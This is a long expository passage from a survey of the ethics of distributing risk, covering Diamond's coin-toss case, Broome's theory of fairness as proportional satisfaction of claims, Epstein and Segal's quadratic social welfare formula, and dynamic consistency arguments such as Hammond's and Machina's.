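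The choice of equally distributed equivalent affects how often society interferes. The minimum and the two-person Gini formula, (3 × lower + higher)/4, follow people's expected utilities whenever risk cannot change who is better off than whom. Suppose Bob has 5 and Ann can exchange 2 for an even chance of 4.4 or nothing. The Gini formula scores the gamble at 2.9 and the safe option at 2.75, so society lets her take it. The square-root formula scores them at about 2.97 and 3.33, so society stops her. Fleurbaey shows that if a continuous and anonymous ranking satisfies dominance and always respects people's preferences about risks that cannot change who is better off than whom, it must be a generalised Gini formula, which gives a fixed weight to each position from worst off to best off. Utilitarianism is the case with equal weights.

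Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber later looked for a criterion of this type that is unaffected by the utilities of the dead. They show in *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) that it must be either utilitarian or multiplicative. A simple multiplicative criterion scores (a, b) at √(ab). If b is fixed, √b is a common factor in every score and doesn't affect the ranking. This criterion ranks E above M and J above T, as the egalitarian wants. It doesn't work with negative utilities, and the general result also holds only when people's utilities stay within certain limits.

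Both views sometimes overrule people. Expected prioritarianism does so even when everyone shares the same fate, and Fleurbaey's criterion does so when a risk changes how well off people are relative to someone it doesn't affect. Overruling people seems worse in the prioritarian case, because the farmers' shared gamble can't leave one worse off than the other, so forbidding it protects nobody from inequality. A prioritarian would answer that their concern isn't inequality, because a life that goes badly is bad however others fare.

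### Prospects under different names

The philosopher Anna Mahtani argues in *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* that the farmers' case for M was never as clear as it seemed, because ex ante Pareto is not fully defined. Frege's puzzle is about names. The ancient Greeks called Venus Hesperus when they saw it in the evening and Phosphorus when they saw it in the morning, without knowing that the two were the same object. Someone who didn't know this could expect to see Hesperus tonight but not Phosphorus. What people believe about a thing can depend on how they refer to it, and so can the chances they assign to a person.

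Mahtani's example has the same numbers as E and M. Penelope, a doctor, has one dose of a medicine for two patients, Alice and Belinda. A full dose gives a patient 10, half a dose 4, and no dose 0. Reception tells her that a Ms Smith has arrived and that a Ms Jones is delayed. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which, and she thinks both possibilities are equally likely. She can give the dose to the first patient to arrive or split it.

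| | Alice | Belinda | Ms Smith | Ms Jones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Split the dose | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Both patients have better prospects under "first come, first served" if Penelope thinks of them as Alice and Belinda. If she thinks of them as Ms Smith and Ms Jones, one has better prospects and the other has worse. They are the same two people, so the principle that she should choose what gives everyone better prospects has no clear implication until we specify which names to use.

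Almost any uncertainty produces rival names. When a coin has landed out of sight, "the F" can refer to Alice if it shows heads and Belinda if it shows tails. Mahtani sees no good reason to exclude such artificial names, since someone who had seen the coin could tell Penelope so much about the F that she would know more about that person than about Alice.

Ex ante Pareto turns into utilitarianism if a policy counts as better for everyone whenever it is better for everyone under at least one set of names. Suppose Penelope gives the whole dose to Alice, who then has 10 while Belinda has 0. The F is equally likely to be Alice or Belinda, and so is the other patient. Each therefore expects 5, which is more than the 4 they get from splitting. A policy with a larger total can nearly always be made to look better for everyone in this way.

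Mahtani prefers to say that a policy is better for everyone only if it is better for everyone under every set of names. On this reading, Penelope can split the dose without violating the principle, and a society can choose E over M. The same reasoning lets an egalitarian prefer J to T. If "the F" names whoever wins the coin toss under T, the F has 1 under T and expects 1/2 under J, while the other person has 0 under T and expects 1/2 under J.

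The principle still has some force. If two people both get 9 on heads and nothing on tails, each expects 4.5 under any name, so the principle requires society to prefer this to 4 each for certain. Expected prioritarians still violate the principle, though Fleurbaey's criterion doesn't violate it here. But the stronger axiom that caused the trouble with Ann and Bob no longer applies. Mahtani describes Martha, who can exchange 4 for a gamble that gives her 9 on heads and nothing on tails, and Neil, who has 15 whatever happens. Let "the H" be Martha on heads and Neil on tails, and let "the H*" be the other person. The H* expects 7.5 if Martha gambles and 9.5 if she doesn't, so the gamble is no longer better for everyone.

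This is too permissive. Martha wants the gamble and Neil has no stake in it. A society that stopped her could hardly justify this to her by pointing out that the H* would be worse off, since the H* is either Martha, who accepts the risk, or Neil, who isn't affected. The names that matter to the people involved are the ones by which they recognise themselves. Alice knows whether she is the first to arrive, so she will not object or consent as someone with an even chance of being first. Mahtani's argument is most persuasive in Penelope's case, where the patients already know things that she doesn't and are unanimous only in her calculation. The farmers' case is different, because neither farmer knows more than society does and both still ask for the toss.

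### Keeping both principles

In *How to Be an Ex Post Egalitarian and an Ex Ante Paretian* (2017), Ittay Nissan-Rozen tried to reconcile the two sides. In the farmers' example, dominance leads an egalitarian to E and ex ante Pareto leads to M, so anyone who wants to keep both equality and Pareto must give up dominance or say that the numbers don't capture everything relevant.

An ex post egalitarian who gives up dominance would let the farmers toss the coin and then regret the result however it lands. The ex ante egalitarian already does this, so it is hard to see what judging by final results would add, except where there is no risk or people disagree.

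The alternative is to count inequality as a harm to the people who live with it. Suppose that having such different amounts of water makes each farmer worse off by 2, perhaps because they can no longer be friends. M then leads to (8, −2) or (−2, 8), and each farmer expects 3. Both now prefer to split the water, and E is better according to equality, dominance and Pareto. But the harm has to be large enough. If inequality makes each farmer worse off by only 0.5, each still expects 4.5 from the toss, and the conflict returns for anyone who thinks (4, 4) better than (9.5, −0.5). An egalitarian who thinks inequality bad even when it makes nobody's life worse can't use this solution.

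## Counting fair treatment as part of the outcome, from 1984

Someone who prefers T to S can keep independence by counting how the drug was allocated as part of the outcome. Diamond's derivation treats "the first person got the drug" as a single outcome, however it came about. If getting the drug after a fair toss is instead a different outcome from getting it because an official picked you, S and T have no outcome in common, and independence no longer makes them equal. The British philosopher and economist John Broome took up Diamond's example in *Uncertainty and Fairness* (1984) and gave the fullest version of this reply in his book *Weighing Goods* (1991).

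Let a star mark an outcome that follows a fair toss. S gives (1, 0) for certain, and T is now an even chance of (1, 0)\* or (0, 1)\*. The derivation runs as follows:

1. By anonymity, (1, 0)\* and (0, 1)\* are equally good.
2. Mix each of them half and half with (1, 0)\*. Mixing (0, 1)\* with (1, 0)\* gives T. Mixing (1, 0)\* with itself gives (1, 0)\* for certain, which is not S.
3. By independence, T is as good as (1, 0)\* for certain.

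With the stars added, the second step no longer produces S. The argument also fails if it starts from the outcomes without stars, because mixing (0, 1) with (1, 0) gives a lottery in which nobody has had a fair toss, and that isn't T. Statewise dominance is no longer a problem either. If a starred outcome is better than the same outcome without a star, T is better than S whichever way the coin lands.

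### Claims and proportion

This reply needs an explanation of why the toss makes an outcome better. Broome starts with *claims*, which are those reasons for giving a person a good that are duties owed to that person. If one patient is a surgeon who would go on to save others, that is a reason to treat the surgeon, but it does not strengthen the surgeon's claim. Claims can come from need, rights or a debt of gratitude, among other things. In Broome's view, fairness requires that "claims should be satisfied in proportion to their strength", so equal claims should be satisfied equally.

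Fairness in this sense is purely comparative, so if there is one dose and two equal claims, Piller points out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, throwing the dose away is perfectly fair. Broome accepts this. But claims also ought to be satisfied, which is a separate requirement, and the benefit of treating somebody usually outweighs the unfairness of leaving somebody else out, though not always. Piller describes children who can't agree on a Sunday outing and would rather stay at home than let a coin decide, because they can't bear to see a sibling win.

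A lottery is less fair than throwing the drug away, but fairer than simply giving it to the first patient. The lottery gives both patients the same chance, but only one of them gets the drug. Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, already describes the fairness of a lottery as "less than perfect" for this reason. Giving the drug to the first patient makes both their chances and their outcomes unequal.

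Broome adds in *Weighing Goods* that unfairness is always unfairness *to* somebody. A person whose claim gets less than its due is harmed, even if they feel no resentment, and that harm belongs in the description of how their life went. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a fair toss is a harm of 0.1 and being passed over without a toss is a harm of 0.3. In the slow toss from Diamond's case, the delay reduces the winner's utility to 0.9.

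| | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | (1, −0.3) | (1, −0.3) | (1, −0.3) | 0.7 |
| Slow toss | (0.9, −0.1) | (−0.1, 0.9) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| T | (1, −0.1) | (−0.1, 1) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.9 |
| J | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

Harsanyi's formula now ranks T above S. It also ranks the slow toss above S, and the slow toss is no longer certain to end badly, because (0.9, −0.1) is no longer a worse distribution than (1, −0.3). The formula ranks J above T, since under J both claims always get the same satisfaction. Both people now have better prospects under J, so the Pareto principle also ranks J above T. An egalitarian can have all of these preferences without violating any of Harsanyi's axioms.

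### Disputes about Broome's fairness

Other philosophers have attacked almost every part of this account, including the claim that throwing the good away is perfectly fair. Brad Hooker asks whether someone who owes money to two people, and burns it instead of repaying either, has treated them fairly. *How to be absolutely fair, Part I* is part of a recent line of work that keeps Broome's idea that fairness concerns claims but adds an absolute element, so that leaving everybody's claim unmet can also be unfair. Piller defends the comparative notion by imagining a teacher who marks essays by throwing dice. The students have good reason to complain, but if the teacher then marked one essay properly, that student would have a new complaint, about not getting the same chance with the dice as everyone else.

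A second dispute is about unequal claims. Broome thinks two equally hungry people should each have a 50% chance of the only food, and finds it implausible that one person's chance should drop to zero as soon as he is very slightly less needy. So Broome favours weighted lotteries, at least when claims are close. Hooker replies with the example of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another's little finger. If the life matters a thousand times as much, it seems mad to accept even a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving the finger instead.

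Piller thinks Broome can agree with Hooker. With claims of 51 and 49, giving the good directly to the stronger claimant denies a 49% chance to someone with nearly as strong a claim, while a weighted lottery risks only a slightly unfair result. With claims of 90 and 10, the lottery risks a very unfair result to preserve the weaker claimant's 10% chance. Piller's argument is plausible, but the proportion principle doesn't supply this weighing. Lazenby (2014) objects to weighing a lottery's fairness against the fairness of its result, and holds that a lottery's fairness counts only between options whose results are equally fair. Lazenby's view still supports T over S, because in both, one claimant gets everything and an equal claimant gets nothing.

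Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2014), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, argue that officials can almost never calculate the right weights for a lottery, and that a wrongly weighted lottery is unfair. This objection does little to weaken the reply to Diamond, which relies only on the case of equal claims.

The third dispute, which matters more here, is over Broome's claim that an equal chance gives each claimant "a sort of surrogate satisfaction". Peter Stone and Tim Henning took this to mean that a chance of the drug is a substitute for the drug, and objected that it is not. Cutting a cake in half leaves nothing over, but after two people have each received a 50% chance of the drug, there is still a whole dose to hand out, and one of them gets it. Piller answers that they have misread Broome. On Piller's reading, the lottery partly satisfies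 the requirement of fairness, because giving people chances is one of the ways we treat them. That argument doesn't depend on whether a chance is worth having for its own sake.

### Can any preference be redescribed?

If Diamond can avoid violating independence by describing outcomes more finely, so can everybody else. People who seem to violate independence in Allais's example can say that ending up with nothing is worse after giving up a sure £2,400. Getting nothing is then a different outcome in each of the two choices, so they haven't violated the axiom. If outcomes are described finely enough, the axiom doesn't exclude any pattern of choices.

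Broome raised this worry himself about a simpler axiom, transitivity, asking "Where will it all end?" Mamou (2018) sets out the example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. Maurice prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences seem to form a cycle, but Maurice explains that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering and not when it is Rome. Staying at home is therefore two different options, and his preferences are transitive.

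Broome offered two ways to stop it. One is the *principle of individuation*, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to distinguish outcomes as finely as we like, but hold that reason requires us to be indifferent between them when the difference isn't worth caring about. Either way, somebody has to judge which differences are worth caring about. Broome thinks this refutes "moderate Humeans", who hold that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other.

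Not everyone accepts that conclusion. James Dreier suggested asking Maurice to compare mountaineering with staying at home when he could have gone to Rome. Maurice can never face that choice, but his answer would show whether he cares about the distinction. Mamou objects that the test gives wrong results for people who make the same choices for other reasons. Mamou thinks decision theory assumes that a description already includes whatever the person cares about, and that choosing the right description belongs to another theory.

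Moderate Humeans have some reason to resist Broome's restriction, because it limits what individuals may want. The difficulty is smaller for Diamond's example, where the ranking is a moral one and must include judgements about what matters anyway. But the restriction also creates a problem for Diamond's supporters. Harsanyi could accept the principle of individuation and reply that a past chance which came to nothing is not worth caring about. In that case (1, 0) and (1, 0)\* are the same outcome, and S and T tie again. The redescription shows that someone who values fair chances can be consistent, but whether they are right to value them remains open, and neither side can use independence to settle it.

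### Winning a fair toss for certain

The third line of the new derivation includes the prospect of (1, 0)\* for certain. This would guarantee that the first person wins a fair toss, but a toss with a guaranteed winner isn't fair. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory still assumes that people can rank this prospect, because it builds its utility scale from lotteries over every outcome with every set of probabilities. Broome called the corresponding assumption in Savage's theory, that any outcome can go with any state of the world, the *rectangular field assumption*. The same problem arises in reverse with a coin toss that decides who gets the drug "without a toss".

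Ordinary outcomes cause a milder form of the problem. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather if a coin lands on heads. No coin can control the weather, but we can imagine one that does, whereas a guaranteed win in a fair toss is a contradiction. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, accept that Diamond's case calls for care in describing outcomes, but question whether those descriptions can include fairness without contradiction.

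The theory Broome examined in 1990, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised and the mathematician Ethan Bolker put into axioms, avoids this problem. In it, people rank propositions, roughly by how good it would be to learn that they are true. The value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by how likely each is if one of them is true. So "officials hold a fair toss" divides into "they hold one and the first person wins" and "they hold one and the second person wins", each with half the probability. Each of these is meaningful without imagining a toss that can go only one way. The theory replaces the independence axiom with a weaker one, that "A or B" is never better than both A and B or worse than both.

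Broome proved a version of Harsanyi's theorem in this theory, but only with strong assumptions. There must be no limit to how good or bad things can be for each person, and for anything that matters to one person, there must be something that matters equally to them and not at all to anyone else. He needs these assumptions to show that everyone must agree about probabilities. If people already agree, as they do in Diamond's and Myerson's examples, much milder assumptions are enough to derive Harsanyi's sum. So the technical objection is serious for the textbook version of expected utility theory but much less serious for Broome's reply as a whole.

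### Are chances good in themselves?

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, think that redescribing outcomes hides what people value. They describe a father who has a spare watch and plans to give it to one of his two children. The other, Bob, doesn't want the watch, but is outraged until his father agrees to toss a coin for it. We could say that Bob prefers "no watch and fair treatment" to "no watch and unfair treatment", but these differ only in that Bob had a chance of getting the watch in the first. In their view, it is more honest to say that Bob values the chance.

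Most of economics assumes the opposite, which they call *Chance Neutrality*: once we know whether something has happened, it no longer matters how likely it was. They prove that this assumption leads to the expected utility formula in three steps, using Jeffrey's theory:

1. The value of a lottery is the average value of "this prize, from this lottery" over all of its prizes, weighted by how strongly we believe we will get each one.
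2. If we know the chances, our beliefs should match them. Philosophers call this the Principal Principle, after David Lewis. So the weights are the chances.
3. By Chance Neutrality, "this prize, from this lottery" is worth the same as the prize. So the lottery is worth the chance-weighted average of its prizes.

The third step removes the stars when applied to S and T. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the first two steps but reject the third, because they find nothing irrational in caring about chances. They can do this without rejecting independence, because independence and the Principal Principle together don't imply Chance Neutrality.

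Their 2023 paper uses this to explain why a toss is better. Suppose the first 50% chance of a kidney is worth more to a person than the second, just as a first sum of money is worth more than a second. If a 50% chance is worth 0.6 of a kidney, a fair toss between two patients is worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to either of them is worth 1. Even a planner who only adds up the value of people's prospects will then toss the coin. But if patients dislike risk so much that a 50% chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney, the toss is worth 0.5 and the same planner will avoid it.

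An experiment by Daniel Ellsberg gives Bradley and Stefánsson independent evidence for the first attitude. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", so they choose the known chance both times. *Ellsberg's Paradox and the Value of Chances* explains both this preference and the liking for fair lotteries by supposing that extra chances are worth less and less. The chance of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3. If extra chances are worth less and less, the possible gain from a chance above 1/3 doesn't make up for the possible loss from one below it, so a known 1/3 is better.

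This explanation doesn't really account for fairness, because it can favour unequal lotteries between people with equal needs. Suppose Ann and Bob need the kidney equally, and a chance p of getting it is worth √p to Ann and p to Bob. The total value is then highest, at 1.25, when Ann has a 25% chance and Bob has 75%. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that unequal lotteries can be best for reasons like this, and suggest that planners who don't know people's attitudes to chances should treat them alike. They also point out that a planner who cares about equality can want to equalise chances simply because chances are goods. That argument is closer to what Diamond had in mind, and it doesn't depend on how quickly additional chance loses value.

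Both arguments require that a person who loses a toss is better off than one who loses without a toss. Defenders of Harsanyi deny this, and so does the bioethicist Nir Eyal. In *Against Fair Chances*, Eyal argues against both Diamond and Broome that fairness doesn't apply directly to risks and prospects, and that making prospects equal has no value in itself.

### What happens to Harsanyi's theorem

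The redescription preserves independence but can conflict with Pareto. Suppose the drug will go to whichever patient is a friend of the official on duty, and each patient is equally likely to have a friend on duty. Each has a 50% chance, as with a coin toss. If fairness is an impersonal value, which makes society better without making anyone's life better, both patients are indifferent between the two methods but society prefers the coin, which violates Pareto indifference. Society also violates strict Pareto if it would accept the slow toss, which gives each patient an expected 0.45 instead of 0.5, to avoid favouritism.

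Gustafsson and Kowalczyk describe the Pareto principle as an expression of ethical individualism, the view that moral evaluation depends only on how things are for individuals. Epstein and Segal make a similar point, and cite Broome's theory of fairness as one that looks beyond people's own rankings. Broome can keep both fairness and individualism only because he counts unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it.

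The harm of unfairness must then exist even for patients whose preferences don't reflect it, because they never learn how the official decided or care only about getting the drug. So Broome replaces the Pareto principle with a principle about what is good for people, whatever they prefer, and assumes that each person's good satisfies the expected utility axioms. Bradley and Stefánsson likewise say that a chance is good for someone whether or not they want it. Harsanyi's theorem still holds mathematically, but it no longer starts from people's preferences, and a sum of people's good that already counts unfairness as a harm can't be used to argue against people who care about fairness.

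The same method helps much less for an egalitarian who worries about Myerson's farmers. In Diamond's example, S and T are equally good before any harm in being passed over is counted, so even the smallest such harm makes T better. The farmers' toss is much better than splitting the water before any such harm is counted, so only a large harm to the loser could reverse the order.

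## Ex ante egalitarianism without independence, from 1989

Someone who thinks that losing a fair toss is just as bad as being passed over without one, and who still prefers T to S, can't use Broome's reply and has to give up independence. Economists had already weakened the axiom in several ways to allow choices like Allais's, but a modest weakening doesn't allow Diamond's.

*Betweenness* is the principle that a mixture of two equally good lotteries is as good as either of them. It follows from independence but doesn't imply it. Lotteries over three outcomes can be drawn as points in a triangle with the outcomes at its corners. Under independence, the lines that join equally good lotteries are straight and parallel. Under betweenness they are still straight but can have different slopes, which permits Allais's choices.

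Betweenness still rules out Diamond's preference for T over S. T is a mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are equally good by anonymity, so betweenness makes T as good as S. A society that prefers T therefore needs curved indifference lines, so that a lottery halfway between two equally good ones is better than both.

### A quadratic formula

Epstein and Segal worked out in 1992 what such a society could look like. They kept Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals, the strict form of ex ante Pareto, and continuity. In place of independence they put two axioms:

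- *Mixture symmetry*: if p and q are equally good, then αp + (1 − α)q is as good as (1 − α)p + αq.
- *Randomization preference*: if p and q are equally good for society, but somebody strictly prefers p and somebody else strictly prefers q, then tossing a fair coin between them is better than either.

Independence implies mixture symmetry but rules out randomization preference. In Diamond's example, mixture symmetry implies that a toss giving the first patient a 1/3 chance is as good as one giving them a 2/3 chance. Epstein and Segal defend the general version by arguing that if society finds p and q equally good, it has judged that the claims of the people who favour p balance the claims of those who favour q. Preferring to give p the larger probability would contradict that judgment by favouring one group.

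The second axiom doesn't apply when everyone is indifferent between p and q, because then nobody has a competing claim. Together with Pareto and continuity, the two axioms imply that the fair coin toss is the single best mixture of p and q whenever people disagree about them.

Epstein and Segal reject extending mixture symmetry to three equally good lotteries, which would mean that swapping the probabilities of any two never matters. Suppose the first lottery is (1, 0) and the second and third are both (0, 1). Mixing them with probabilities of 1/2, 0 and 1/2 gives a fair toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the first two probabilities gives 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which is (0, 1) for certain. The extended axiom would therefore make a fair toss no better than (0, 1) for certain.

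Their theorem is that society's ranking satisfies all these conditions exactly when it follows a function W of people's expected utilities with three properties. W is quadratic, meaning it is a sum of squares, products and single utilities, each multiplied by a constant. It rises whenever anyone's expected utility rises. And it is strictly *quasi-concave*, meaning that if two different lists of expected utilities have the same value of W, the list halfway between them has a higher value.

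As in Harsanyi's proof, the first step is to write a lottery's social value as W(x, y), where x and y are the two people's expected utilities. On a straight line between two points of equal social value, mixture symmetry implies that any two points equally far from the midpoint also have equal value, and randomization preference implies that value rises towards the midpoint. So society ranks points on this line by how close they are to the midpoint, just as the curve 1 − t² does if t is the distance from the midpoint. The hard part is to show that a single rescaling of W makes it quadratic along every line, and Epstein and Segal take this result from their earlier work with the economist Soo Hong Chew.

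Conversely, any quadratic W satisfies mixture symmetry. The score of αu + (1 − α)v minus the score of (1 − α)u + αv is (2α − 1)(W(u) − W(v)), which is zero when u and v have equal scores.

### The two examples under the formula

Epstein and Segal's simplest example treats people alike. For two people with positive utilities, it is W = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and 0 ≤ k < 1. If k were 1, W would equal (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks prospects in the same order as u₁ + u₂.

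| | Expected utilities | W with k = 1/4 | W with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (1, 0) | 0.25 | 1 |
| T | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.625 | 1 |
| J | (1/2, 1/2) | 0.625 | 1 |
| (10, 0) for certain | (10, 0) | 25 | 100 |
| E | (4, 4) | 40 | 64 |
| M | (5, 5) | 62.5 | 100 |

With k = 1/4, society tosses the coin for the drug. It prefers splitting the water to giving one farmer the whole stream, so it cares about equality when outcomes are certain. It also lets the farmers toss for the stream, as both of them want. Harsanyi's premises rule out this combination, and a society that judges by final results can't have it either. The drawback is that T and J tie, because W does not depend on how one person's luck relates to another's.

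Epstein and Segal also give a form of the formula that is easier to interpret. With two people and k = 1/4, W = 2.5 × (mean² − 0.6 × variance), where the mean is the average utility and the variance is the average squared distance from it. For (10, 0) the mean is 5 and the variance is 25, so W = 2.5 × (25 − 15) = 25. The weight on the variance, here 0.6, measures how much society dislikes inequality of prospects, and it falls to 0 as k approaches 1.

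In this form, the zero of the utility scale matters. If both farmers had 10 more in every outcome, (10, 0) would become (20, 10) and score 525, while (4, 4) would become (14, 14) and score only 490, so society would now give one farmer the whole stream. Epstein and Segal therefore assume that it is meaningful to say that one person is twice as well off as another. Diamond's complaint about S does not require such a strong assumption.

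Mixture symmetry is also a stronger assumption than it appears. An ex ante egalitarian who adds up the square roots of people's expected utilities finds (9, 0) and (1, 4) equally good, with a score of 3 each. By this standard, the best lottery between them gives (9, 0) a probability of 5/8 rather than 1/2. Moving from (1, 4) to (9, 0) gives the first person 8 and takes only 4 from the second, so there is some reason to favour (9, 0), and it need not be bias. The problem doesn't arise in Diamond's own case, where the two options mirror each other.

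Epstein and Segal acknowledge that any strictly quasi-concave function of expected utilities can express a concern for fair chances. Anyone who doubts mixture symmetry can use another of these functions, such as the sum of the square roots of expected utilities. The same objection applies to all of them.

### Tossing again

If society prefers a toss to giving someone the good, it seems to have a reason to toss again as soon as the coin has landed. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a mother who has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. Abigail wins. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat and can still do either, so she should toss again. If she does and he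 wins, Abigail can make the same argument.

With k = 1/4, giving Abigail the treat scores 0.25 and tossing again scores 0.625, no matter how many tosses there have been, so a mother who reapplies the formula after each toss will never hand over the treat.

She does worse still if each further toss uses up some of the treat. Suppose the treat is an ice cream worth 1 that loses 0.1 through melting with each further toss. Giving the winner of the first toss an ice cream worth 1 scores 0.25, while tossing again for one worth 0.9 scores about 0.51, so she tosses again. She makes eight further tosses in all, stopping when the ice cream is worth 0.2 and another toss would not make up for the melting. Each child began with an even chance of an ice cream worth 1 and ends up having had an even chance of one worth 0.2. At the start, both would have preferred her to stop after the first toss.

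Philosophers call this kind of argument a *money pump*, because someone takes a series of steps, preferring each one, and reaches a result that is worse by their own standards. Gustafsson (2022) argues that we can use money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) replies on behalf of people who violate independence, arguing that if someone values features of a prospect for their own sake, their resulting behavior over a series of choices doesn't show that they are irrational. That may excuse a mother who pays for one fair toss, but not one who pays for nine, since by her own formula the children's prospects fell from 0.625 to 0.025.

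### Hammond's argument for independence

Hammond's argument about consistent planning turns this objection into a general case for independence. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, considers rules for making choices in a *decision tree*, a diagram in which some branching points are choices and others are chance events. He places three conditions on such a rule:

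- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule covers every logically possible finite tree.
- *Consistency*: at any point in a tree, the rule recommends what it would recommend if the rest of the tree were a separate problem.
- *Consequentialism*: if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule leads to the same lotteries in both.

These conditions imply that the rule follows a ranking of lotteries that obeys independence. Suppose p is better than q. In one tree, there is a probability α that society gets to choose between p and q, and otherwise it gets r. By consistency, it chooses p if it can, so the tree yields αp + (1 − α)r. In a second tree, society chooses at the start between αp + (1 − α)r and αq + (1 − α)r. The same lotteries are available in both trees, so by consequentialism it must choose the mixture with p, as independence requires.

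If Abigail wins the toss, the mother can give her the treat or toss again, and she would toss again if this choice stood alone. If Benjamin wins, he gets the treat. Hammond's conditions therefore imply that, at the start, she should prefer a lottery that gives Benjamin a 3/4 chance to one that gives each child 1/2. She prefers the fair lottery, so she must break one of the conditions. If she breaks consistency, she will make plans and later revise them, although nothing unforeseen has happened. This is Hammond's main complaint against people who reject expected utility theory.

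Machina answers that the mother should violate consequentialism. Most mothers would tell Benjamin that he has had his chance, and Machina thinks they would be right. In his view, when someone has borne a risk and the bad result didn't occur, the risk is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but it is still relevant. The same is true of Benjamin's chance of the treat.

Hammond allows a different response. He holds that anything of ethical relevance can count as a consequence, including a resolution to act in a certain way and whether people kept to it. "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" can then be a separate outcome, as in Broome's reply. Philosophers have complained that such a broad definition makes consequentialism an empty truth. Hammond accepts that it becomes a tautology unless someone specifies the consequences, and would rather argue about which consequences matter.

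But this brings back the problem of getting the outcome "winning a fair toss" for certain, because some logically possible trees attach that outcome to a branch without any toss. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, still requires the rule to cover such trees.

Widening the consequences would not lead Hammond to ex post egalitarianism either. In the 1992 paper he also assumes that only each person's own chances matter, however they are correlated with other people's, so T and J tie. By also assuming that society follows a person's welfare whenever a decision affects only that person, he derives a sum of individual welfares.

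### Counting the branch that did not happen

Epstein and Segal formalize the answer that Benjamin has had his chance. After a chance event, society should rank its remaining options by how good each would have been as part of the original plan, including the branch that did not occur. Suppose that branch had probability α and would have led to q. Society now ranks p above p′ exactly when it ranked αq + (1 − α)p above αq + (1 − α)p′ at the start.

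If the mother gives Abigail the treat after she wins the toss, the whole plan gave each child a 1/2 chance, which scores 0.625. If she tosses again, the whole plan gave Abigail a 1/4 chance and Benjamin a 3/4 chance, which scores about 0.53. So she gives Abigail the treat. The children's own preferences obey independence, so they don't need to be adjusted for the outcome that didn't occur.

Epstein and Segal show that if the original W is quadratic, so is the updated one, with only the coefficients on the linear terms changed. With k = 1/4, the mother's formula after Abigail wins is W + 2u₁ + u₂/2, where u₁ and u₂ are Abigail's and Benjamin's utilities. Benjamin gets less extra weight because he would have done well on the branch that didn't occur. With k = 1, both would get the same extra weight, so a utilitarian can ignore the past.

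Their own example shows that the problem extends beyond repeated tosses. Two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. Health adds 10 to a person's utility, one unit of money adds 2, and two units add 3. Society maximises the product u₁ × u₂. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money. Each then has an expected utility of 5 + 2 = 7, and the product is 49.

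Suppose the first person wins the health before anyone has handed out the money. If society still uses the product, the choice looks like this:

| | Utilities after the toss | u₁u₂ | u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to the plan | (12, 2) | 24 | 172 |
| Give the loser all the money | (10, 3) | 30 | 156 |

Under the old formula, society should give all the money to the loser. If both people had known in advance that society would do this, each would have expected 6.5 instead of 7, so the change of plan is worse for both by their original expectations.

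The last column gives the updated formula. On the branch that didn't occur, the utilities would have been (2, 12). Adding these to the actual utilities and multiplying the two sums gives (u₁ + 2)(u₂ + 12), which is u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ plus a constant. If society uses this formula, it keeps to its plan.

Under the rule, society also does not split the water after Myerson's farmers have tossed a coin for the stream. With k = 1/4, giving the stream to the winner completes a plan worth (5, 5), which scores 62.5. Splitting the water after the first farmer wins completes a plan worth (2, 7), which scores 41.25.

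### Chances that are gone

Critics dislike the updating rule because it makes present choices depend on things that never happened, which is a mistake in most decisions. Someone who has wasted money on a bad film should not sit through it for that reason, and it seems equally odd for a mother to treat her two children differently because of a coin she has already tossed.

The objection is strongest when the original plan was one of several equally good ones. Suppose the mother knows that a second treat will arrive after the toss, and each treat adds 1 to the utility of the child who eats it. She can plan to give each child one treat or to give the winner both. Each child's expected utility is 1 under either plan, so she is indifferent, and she chooses to give the winner both. Abigail wins. If the mother now gave the second treat to Benjamin, the plan as a whole would have given Abigail an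 expected utility of 1/2 and Benjamin 3/2, because he would have had both treats if he had won. That plan scores about 2.1, while giving Abigail both treats scores 2.5. So under the updating rule, it is better for Abigail to have both treats than for each child to have one.

If the mother had chosen the other plan, Benjamin should have one. The children and the treats are the same in the two cases, which differ only in what would have happened if the coin had landed the other way.

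A supporter can reply that Benjamin accepted the arrangement and would have kept both treats if he had won. This is a good reason to honour the plan, but it is our usual reason for keeping promises. A utilitarian can share it, since people stop trusting an official who abandons a draw whenever the result looks bad. Epstein and Segal mention this loss of credibility. Their rule goes further by applying the same weights even when nobody made a promise or knew about the toss.

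An official who takes over after the toss must also know the odds of every earlier draw and, as with nature's lottery, decide how far back to go.

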